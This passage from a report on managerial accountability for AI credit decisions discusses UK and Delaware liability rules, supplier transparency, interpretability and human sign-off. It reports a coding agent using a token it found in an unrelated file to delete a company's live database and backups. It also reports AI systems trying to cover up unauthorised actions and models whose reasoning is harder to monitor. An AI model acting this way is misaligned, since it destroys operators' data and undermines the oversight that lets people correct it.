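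In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) reports that he then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if its board cannot decide impartially whether to sue, and this board could. An officer's exposure to shareholder suits in Delaware therefore depends partly on whether the board is able to make that decision impartially.

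### The UK's Senior Managers regime

In UK financial services, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a firm's business. It began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most authorised financial firms, including consumer lenders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, enforces it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

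Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove all three. Parliament had meant to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and in line with regulation, and a manager can breach either the duty or these rules without acting in bad faith.

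The regulators see no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the heads of operations and risk. But it thinks a senior manager in charge of credit applications could also have to answer for the AI used on them, even if a colleague runs the IT systems.

### What TSB's chief information officer failed to find out

The PRA's 2023 fine on a former TSB executive shows how much a manager may have to learn about a supplier's system, although the case did not involve AI. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB engaged Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build and run a new platform. TSB moved its customers to the platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online,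 mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets out the case against Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had previously run its Spanish company. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work. In October 2017 a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand the risks this created, and SABIS acknowledged that TSB might not have enough visibility. Some services already on the new platform, including mobile banking and cash machines, were having problems. Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS was able to do the work.

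On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it did not expect its unfinished tests to raise concerns, and that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. The fourth did so on 10 April. All but one of these confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically or ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he attested that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memorandum that included his statement, but did not receive the letter.

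The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS adequately. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15 per cent of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. TSB had already agreed to pay the PRA £18.9 million.

The PRA expected Abarca to know which preparations SABIS had actually completed and how well SABIS controlled its own suppliers. It did not blame him for failing to spot the technical faults, which were mostly in configuration, capacity and coding. Besides having contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules, TSB had to supervise the work in practice.

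In the loan example, the software supplier is in the position of SABIS, and the model provider is like one of the companies SABIS relied on. By the PRA's standard, the head of lending should ask what the supplier has tested, on what kind of applicants, and how it finds out when the model provider changes the model, then ask again if early results look wrong. A letter from the supplier vouching for the system would not be enough.

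The case is an imperfect guide, however, because Abarca settled and no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning. Denis O'Connor also calls it a relatively rare example of action against an individual under the regime. TSB was dealing with a company in its own group, whereas a small lender may be unable to get comparable evidence from a model provider at any price. The only reasonable step left may then be not to use the system for such decisions.

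### Reasonable steps when the system is AI

A manager could do everything that Abarca neglected and still see the system fail. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a senior manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, having been told that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly in ways nobody can yet prevent. The tool cuts decision times from a month to two days. In 95 per cent of cases customers get the same outcome as before, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. At a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that would be 5,000 people. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules. A regulator might accept the decision to launch the tool and still ask why the manager did not stop it when complaints began.

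In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. Some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. The FCA thinks it is reasonable to expect a degree of understanding, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026).

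The FCA's board had meanwhile asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The resulting Mills Review, which came out on 6 July 2026, concludes that the regulatory framework is sound but under strain. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises its scale of five human roles:

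- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and makes recommendations.
- An approver authorises what the AI has prepared.
- An observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

Mills expects the Senior Managers regime to work while people are operators, collaborators or consultants. Once they only approve or observe, the regulator could be unable to identify "a de facto responsible party" because the system is opaque and the model's behaviour changes gradually. The lender's staff would already be only approving or observing if loan officers merely confirmed refusals, or if the system sent them out by itself.

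The regime would still identify a senior manager, because one is always in charge of lending. But the regulator might find that nobody's conduct fell short, which comes close to a responsibility gap in Matthias's original sense. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports the review's suggestion that clearer guidance on reasonable steps, and tools for testing and monitoring AI, could give firms more confidence to adopt it without weakening accountability. Such guidance would help managers know what to do, but it would not help the regulator find a culpable person if a manager followed it and the system still failed.

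The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) followed eight days later. It is an independent report, though often taken for Treasury policy. Rees and Dhawan, who wrote it, are executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group whom the government had appointed as "AI Champions". They recommend that regulators consider explaining how existing rules, including the Senior Managers regime, apply to common uses of AI. They also propose a voluntary scheme in which outside assessors certify AI providers. Regulators might then accept a certificate as evidence of basic checks, though each firm would remain responsible for managing the risks of its own use. An outside assessor's certificate would give a senior manager better evidence than a letter like the one SABIS wrote, but it would not show how the model treats a particular lender's applicants.

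The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted a concern that the PRA had also raised about Abarca and SABIS. The lawyer David Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, complained that the FCA's paper did little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA set out its approach to AI agents and reminded businesses that regulatory obligations stay with them and their senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). This establishes who is responsible for an agent's actions, but not how much they must know about the agent.

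### How much must a manager know?

The table shows how both regimes would apply to the lender's head of lending if the credit system had led the lender to break the law. The verdicts are estimates, since the outcome would depend on the facts.

| What the head of lending did | Delaware's duty of oversight | UK Senior Managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged no reports on how the system treats applicants | Possible breach, if they knew they were neglecting their job | Probable breach |
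| Received reports of unlawful refusals and deliberately ignored them | Probable breach | Probable breach |
| Relied on the supplier's written assurance without checking it | Breach unlikely | Possible breach, as at TSB |
| Tested and monitored the system sensibly, but it failed unexpectedly | No breach | Probably no breach, though Addleshaw Goddard considers a similar case arguable |

The regimes differ most in how they treat a manager who trusts the supplier. Delaware courts ask whether managers had a channel for bad news and paid attention to it. If the supplier conceals a fault, or doesn't know about it, no bad news arrives and the manager is fairly safe. A UK regulator can ask why the manager didn't look for faults. Neither regime requires a manager to understand the model's weights or explain an individual score, so both require much less technical visibility than the lender would need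 to answer its rejected applicant.

### Should personal liability go further?

TSB's fine from the PRA was about 230 times Abarca's. Giorgos Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that companies treat such penalties as another expense, while the executives who made the decisions risk nothing. Tsetis co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, whose leaders are the main target of the article. He recalls that personal liability at Nutrafol kept him awake. He thinks personal liability makes leaders worry about risks that are not on any checklist, make sure they hear about problems early, and accept delays.

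Tsetis wants consequences for executives who release systems they know pose serious risks, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

US food and drug law, which covers supplements, is already stricter than this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to break the law or took part in storing the food. They only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, although an executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence.

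Tsetis's proposal would seldom apply to the head of lending, who buys a system from someone else and may know of no serious risk. Liability that depends on knowledge can also give managers a reason not to ask questions. The UK test weakens that reason, because failing to ask can itself be the breach. A rule like the one in *Park* would weaken it further, but such a rule suits a warehouse, which a company can inspect and clean, better than a hosted model. Tsetis's own experience is also harder to apply to a hosted model, because a supplement maker chooses its ingredients and can test the finished product.

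One objection to stronger personal liability is that it would deter competent people from taking these jobs. In *Caremark*, Allen defended a demanding test for liability partly because it made qualified people more likely to serve as directors. A similar worry had led Delaware's legislature in 1986 to let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. The evidence on AI is thinner and concerns adoption rather than recruitment. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of personal liability may be holding back the use of AI in some areas. This delay is harmful if the tools are sound, but if managers hesitate because they cannot assess a tool's risks, liability is having its intended effect.

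Another objection is that managers will protect themselves with paperwork. The UK government reported that respondents to its 2025 consultation on the Senior Managers regime valued direct accountability but saw unnecessary costs. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* repeats an aim, shared with both regulators, of halving the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust.

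The TSB case partly supports both sides of this argument. The bank had extensive documentation, including more than 40 reports from outside consultants, but the PRA still held Abarca personally responsible. Among other things, it criticised him for not obtaining further formal assurance from SABIS and its suppliers, which a cautious manager could take as advice to collect more letters. But it also expected him to establish whether SABIS had tested, monitored and controlled the companies it depended on, and for that he would have needed evidence of the work itself.

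## Why can managers not see how the systems they answer for work?

The PRA expected TSB's chief information officer to get evidence of his supplier's work. The lender's head of lending could ask for similar evidence about the credit system and still not find out why it turned one applicant down. Other companies hold some of the evidence, and some of it consists of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret as reasons. People inside the lender hold some of it too, but have no occasion to pass it on. If the lender starts using AI agents, they may act in ways that nobody had thought to list.

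### Each company holds part of the evidence

Suppose the lender's website sends each application to the supplier. The supplier's software adds data from a credit reference agency, writes a short description of the applicant and retrieves the relevant passages of the lender's credit policy. It combines these into a prompt, the text containing the model's instructions, and sends it to the model provider's servers. The model returns a rating. The supplier's software converts the rating into a score, lowers the score if it finds certain warning signs, and compares the result with a threshold. If the applicant scores 612 and the threshold is 620, the lender sends a refusal.

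The eight points could have been lost at any of these steps. According to Jankov and Piernot, companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing. With only the application and the score on file, the lender cannot tell whether the model gave a low rating or the supplier's rules lowered a good one.

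The supplier can often guard against unannounced changes to the hosted model by requesting a particular version, but model providers eventually retire old versions. Some products choose the model for the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Even if the model stays the same, its inputs and the software around it may change, so Jankov and Piernot warn that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

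Between the lender's tests in April and the refusal in October, the model provider might have replaced the model, the supplier might have reworded the prompt and the lender might have revised its credit policy. If nobody recorded when each change took effect, any of eight combinations of old and new could have produced the refusal. Rerunning the application today tests only one of them. Even the right combination may not give the same score twice, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The supplier can reduce this randomness, but small differences in how the provider's servers process requests can still alter the output.

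The table lists what the lender would need to reconstruct the refusal, assuming the lender's contract does not guarantee access to the supplier's records.

| What the lender needs | Who holds it | Can the lender get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The application | Lender | Yes |
| The credit reference data used that day | Supplier; the agency has its current file | Only if the supplier or the agency kept a copy from that day |
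| The description of the applicant that went to the model | Supplier | Only if the supplier kept it and agrees to share it |
| The passages retrieved from the credit policy | Lender has the policy; supplier knows which passages the software chose | The policy, if the lender kept the old version; the choice of passages only from the supplier |
| The prompt | Supplier | Perhaps, though the supplier may treat it as a trade secret |
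| The model version and settings | Model provider; supplier knows what it requested | Only through the supplier, if either company kept a record |
| The model's rating and any reasoning it wrote out | Supplier, and perhaps the model provider for a limited time | Only if one of them kept it and agrees to share it |
| The rules, adjustments and threshold in force | Supplier | The threshold probably, the rules perhaps not |
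| Any changes made by the lender's staff | Lender | Yes, if staff recorded what they did and why |
| The score and the refusal letter | Lender | Yes |
| How the provider trained and tested the model | Model provider | Only what the provider publishes or agrees to share |
| Why the model gave this rating to this applicant | Nobody | No, though experiments can show which inputs matter |

The lender can count on only two of the twelve items. It also has no contract with the model provider, so it depends on the supplier to ask on its behalf. Learning the version number may not help much, because once the provider has retired that version, nobody outside the provider can run it again.

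### What model providers publish

Published information fills few of these gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 kinds of information about their main model and how people use it, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average was 40.69, but scores ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM.

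All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, which is useful to deployers. But at least six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Their customers could know that a model had changed without knowing which version had handled a particular request.

Other omissions make it hard to judge a model before buying it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or exposure to the answers. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release.

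The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this does not show that companies became much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different group of companies. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers collected public information on the other six. The index covers models that were current in May 2025 and measures only public disclosure. A large bank might learn more under a confidential contract, though a small lender's supplier probably would not.

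The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation in scores comes from companies' own choices, because some disclose far more than competitors in the same market. Developers can lack information too. IBM and Writer reported that deployers do not tell them how much they use the models or for what purpose.

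A supplier could avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. The lender could then require the supplier to keep every version it used. Access to the weights would not necessarily show how the developer built the model, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights but averaged only about 30 points.

### Why nobody can read the model's reasons

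Even with every record in the table, the lender would not know why the model gave the applicant a low rating. With an old-fashioned credit scorecard, the lender could work out the reason. The scorecard might award 40 points for three years or more in the same job and 15 for less than one. If an applicant loses those 25 points by changing jobs and then misses the threshold by eight, the job change is enough to explain the refusal.

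A neural network has no line of code that states the rule for a decision, and, as Matthias pointed out, nobody can read its weights as rules. The network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. A large language model has billions of weights, each of which may affect its answers on many different subjects.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models fully, by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability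 team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular problems. A lender cannot plan on having a full explanation soon, though neither decision proves that one is impossible.

Researchers can already read some of a model's internal activity. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate that activity into ordinary text, and has found internal content that never appears in the model's answers. Its Jacobian lens picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. It measures how small changes in some of the network's internal numbers affect others, then averages the results over many positions in text to get one fixed translation for each layer.

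The average can be misleading because some positions give very noisy readings. In an October 2026 project reported in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar internal states, made a separate translation for each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning. They asked readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

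A tool of this kind might show that the model represented something like "unstable employment" while rating the applicant. That would be a good clue, but it would not establish how much the concept lowered the rating. The lender could not run the tool anyway, because doing so requires access to the model's internal activity, which providers of hosted models do not normally give customers. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its own models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

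It would be easier to read the model's written reasoning. Many models produce this before they answer, and the supplier could store it with each application. But it may leave out something that affected the result. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lender that moves to a newer model could get better decisions but less informative records of them.

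Even developers sometimes have to investigate to find out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey describes a growing need for such investigations after AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Anthropic can assign a research team with full access to the model, whereas the lender has only one disputed refusal to examine and a supplier's help desk to ask.

The lender can still test the model from outside by submitting the same application several times, changing only how long the applicant has been in the job. If the score consistently rises from about 612 to about 640, time in the job probably affects the score in the version now running. The test does not explain how the model produces that effect, and the result may not hold for the version that made the original decision, but it might be enough to show that the lender has a problem.

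### What the organisation knows but the manager does not

Other staff at the lender may already have some of the missing information. The engineers might know that the supplier changed its software in September. The lawyers have the contract, which may give the lender an unused right to request information. The complaints team may have noticed that many unhappy applicants had just changed jobs. But the head of lending receives a monthly refusal rate, which barely moves because these applicants are a small share of the total. The staff who review refusals might have spotted the pattern if they had had time.

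For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose jobs involved AI, from cybersecurity staff to a head of customer support. All worked at organisations that already used AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation or communicated poorly, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Ten also said they had to rely on "blind faith" that other companies were following the rules. Thirteen found it a major challenge to explain what AI models do, and the same number complained of a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks.

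Three interviewees regarded the provider or product developer as accountable for the system. A manager who believes this may never ask for the evidence the lender needs. The study used 15 interviews with people recruited from the researchers' own professional networks, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. But the answers suggest that communication problems persist after a company has moved beyond its first experiments with AI.

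The lender may not have a complete list of the AI it uses. A loan officer reviewing a borderline application might paste the applicant's bank statements into a public chatbot, ask for a summary and refuse the loan based on that summary. The lender's file would show a human decision. If the applicant complained, the head of lending would ask the supplier for records of a system that had not caused the refusal, and nobody would think to check whether the officer had used a chatbot.

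*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees admitted breaking their employer's policies when using AI, and 57 per cent said they hid their use of it. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in the problem, and breaking a policy does not always mean using an unregistered tool. But if so many people hide their use of AI, a manager cannot get a reliable list of tools just by asking staff.

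### Agents find routes that nobody listed

Each loan application passes through steps that the supplier designed, but an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it finds. Its possible actions therefore depend on every tool, file and password it can reach. Even if it has only ten possible actions at each step, it could follow 10,000 different sequences of four steps. Most would be pointless or harmless, but nobody can review them all in advance.

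The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Staufer and colleagues, who report the figure, warn that such surveys can reflect hype and conflicts of interest.

An accident in April 2026 shows how an agent can find a dangerous way to do a task. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes what happened to his company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Some of these firms cannot operate without it. An agent from the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and all the backups stored with it by sending a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

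The deletion happened on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. This required a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to a news report in the database.

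A summary on the link-sharing site bubbles.town explains why the token worked. PocketOS had the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it could also delete live storage. Railway did not ask for confirmation or restrict the token to the test environment. It also kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. The deletion took nine seconds, but the disruption lasted much longer. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards.

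Somebody could have found each of these weaknesses beforehand. PocketOS could have searched its own files for tokens, and Railway knew what its tokens could do and where it kept backups. But nobody had put these facts together and asked whether an agent working on a test copy could destroy the live database. A list of the agent's approved tools would not have shown the danger, because the token would not have been on it.

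Crane wrote that the agent had "confessed in writing". That confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an account afterwards, in response to a question. The account may omit or invent reasons, as the model's earlier reasoning can. Railway's record of the request and the token's permissions are more useful because they show what happened and what would have prevented it.

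The damage at PocketOS was at least obvious. If the lender used an agent to chase missing documents, the agent might come across a token that let it edit customer records. It could then wrongly change an applicant's employment history to match an outdated payslip. The credit system would work as designed on the altered data, and the lender might spend weeks examining that system instead of the agent.

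### What agent developers disclose

Organisations may struggle to find out, before they deploy an agent, whether they will be able to trace its actions. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Ten provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed summaries of their reasoning but no detailed record of the tools they used. Twelve of the 30 either gave users no way to monitor usage or only warned them when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

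Safety information was scarcer still. The researchers looked for eight kinds for each of the 30 agents, such as internal test results and outside testing, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was highest for business agents, at 66 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for chat-based ones. Only four agents had their own safety documentation. For the rest, a buyer could at best read about the underlying model, and would learn little about what happens once that model has access to the buyer's files and passwords.

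Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents, so developers may have run tests that they did not publish. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them offered substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products, such as an agent that handles only loans, and developers may have published more since.

Some of the information about an agent in a business tool does not exist until the customer decides which databases the agent can reach and which events start it. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product that neither the vendor nor the customer fully controls or sees into.

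### What nobody can know yet, and what somebody could

The last of the twelve items in the lender's table, a complete account of how the model's weights turned this application into this rating, is the only one that nobody can yet give. More disclosure or record-keeping would not help. Even if the model provider handed over all the weights, the lender would have only billions of numbers. The lender can test how the model behaves, limit what it decides, or use a scorecard that its staff can read, though the scorecard may be less accurate.

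Much of the rest is information that another company has and does not share. The supplier knows its own rules and prompt, and the model provider has test results it does not publish. The lender could obtain this information by negotiating a better contract, and legislators or courts could require disclosure. Suppliers have some good reasons not to publish their exact rules, since fraudsters could write applications to fit them and competitors could copy the product. These reasons are much weaker against showing the rules to the lender in confidence.

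Other facts are missing because nobody wrote them down. If neither the supplier nor the model provider recorded which version of the model rated the applicant, a court can order both to disclose everything they have and still not get an answer. The same is true of the loan officer's unregistered chatbot. Any engineer could record these facts at the time, but they may be impossible to recover months later, so someone has to arrange the records before the decision. Legal duties to keep logs exist for this purpose.

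Agents do not fit neatly into this division. Nobody can list everything an agent might do, but an organisation can find out which passwords and tokens the agent can reach, and remove the dangerous ones. PocketOS needed to know that a token for managing web addresses could also delete its database, but it did not need to predict what its agent would do.

Matthias's argument about learning machines applies most directly to what nobody could have known, but most of what the lender cannot see is either known to someone else or something the lender could have had recorded.

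## Does human sign-off restore responsibility, and who takes the blame when it fails?

A lender that cannot find out why its credit system refused an applicant can still have a loan officer approve each refusal before the letter goes out. This is human sign-off, a person's formal approval of an AI system's output before it takes effect. By Matthias's standard, sign-off closes the responsibility gap in his original sense only if the officer knows enough to notice a wrong refusal and is free to reverse it. If the officer lacks that knowledge or freedom, having signed the refusal does not make it fair to blame them.

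Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced as amended in July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

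Article 26(2) requires the lender's overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(3) otherwise lets the lender decide how to organise its staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Neither article requires a person to approve every refusal. Article 14 comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. "Necessary support" might include enough time, but the text does not state this.

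Lenders have another reason to want a signature, because the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A token approval may not help them, given the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling on banks that rely heavily on a score. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, questions whether a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system, and whether operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the result.

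### When decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) model what happens to human sign-off as the number of decisions grows. They write about software companies where AI agents produce code, automated tests check it and a human reviewer approves it, but they think the argument applies wherever people must individually approve large numbers of automated decisions.

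In this model, a reviewer has authority over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it, whether or not they understand it. They have the capacity to check it if they can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how it came about and how it might be wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to check it.

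Whether reviewers have the capacity to check decisions depends largely on G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H, the number a reviewer can properly verify in that period. As long as G is no larger than H, the reviewer can look into every decision. Once G is larger, the time for each one shrinks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that when G exceeds H by more than some factor τ (tau), there is too little time to understand a decision at all. The reviewer then approves based on whatever quick signals are available, a practice they call "ritual review". They expect the shift to ritual review to be abrupt.

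Suppose the credit system makes 600 decisions a day and one loan officer must approve them all. A proper check takes six minutes, and the officer has six hours a day for the task, so H is 60 decisions a day. G/H is 10, which leaves 36 seconds per decision. If an officer needs at least two minutes to notice anything wrong, τ is 3 and sign-off stops working above 180 decisions a day, less than a third of the number the system makes.

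The lender might respond by asking the supplier for more automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar think this can widen the gap between approving a decision and understanding it. If the supplier adds eight checks, each shown as a green tick that takes three seconds to read, the officer spends 24 of the 36 seconds on ticks and has 12 left for the application. The checks may well catch real errors. But ticks are quicker to read than bank statements, so a busy officer will tend to rely on them and gradually stop opening the file. H then falls further, because the officer gets worse at checking documents without practice.

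Romanchuk and Bondar argue from assumptions and report no measurements. They do not estimate τ for any workplace, their code examples are schematic, and they maintain that the conclusion needs no empirical test. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about reviewing AI-generated material. That argument also depends on stated conditions, including that people can easily submit more material.

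The conclusion is less certain for a lender than for a software company, because AI agents can produce almost unlimited code, while a lender receives only as many applications as people send. The lender could employ ten officers instead of one, or require sign-off only for the 60 most doubtful refusals. Romanchuk and Bondar themselves propose slowing the flow of decisions, making someone answerable for whole batches or systems, or letting the system decide openly and treating the results as the organisation's liability.

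Their definition of capacity is also very demanding, because it requires the officer to know how the refusal came about. The lender often could not find that out even with six hours per application instead of six minutes. The officer could more easily read the application and decide whether they would have lent the money. This check can expose a wrong refusal without explaining it. It requires good evidence about the applicant and enough time to read it, but little knowledge of the model.

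A lender can test whether its officers are doing this, but it needs more than the approval record, where careful and careless approvals look the same. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and checking a sample for quality. It also recommends adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking them before they can do harm. If approval is a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy describes.

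The planted errors are the most informative of these tests because the lender knows the right answer in advance. Suppose it plants 20 refusals of plainly creditworthy applicants over a month, and the officer signs off on 17 of the refusals. The officer has then caught three of the 20 errors. Approval times and rejection rates are harder to interpret, since an officer can be slow and still wrong.

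### What experiments on oversight have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it.

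The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since tested oversight on people who make such decisions for a living. In 2023, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the banking half of the experiment, members of the public had played the borrowers. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300 when invested, and chose how much to return to the lender. On average they returned 108.

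The researchers used this data to train two AI systems to predict who would repay well. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" system ignored both. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of borrowers, chose one from each pair, and was paid according to how much one of the chosen borrowers had returned. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the generic system and a third had the fair one. The hiring half of the study was much the same, but used an arithmetic task instead of a loan.

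The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They followed the AI's advice in about 55 per cent of cases, compared with about half if they had chosen at random between two people. They often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreements did not filter out the bad advice. With the fair system, choices showed less gender bias but no less nationality bias, because participants also overrode it to suit their own preferences.

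These results raise doubts about Article 14. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, a warning at least as direct as a general reminder about automation bias. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that too many decisions can ruin oversight, but these participants made only 12 choices each, so oversight can also fail when the workload is light.

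In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the joint results of people and AI, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. The experiment did not closely resemble real lending. Participants saw only six characteristics of each borrower, had no documents to read, and earned more by picking profitable borrowers than by being fair.

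Experts with fuller files can be much harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment in selective college admissions, in which showing a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the underlying models disagreed substantially. These readers kept their own judgement, so arbitrary differences between models did little damage, though more accurate scores would presumably have done little good either.

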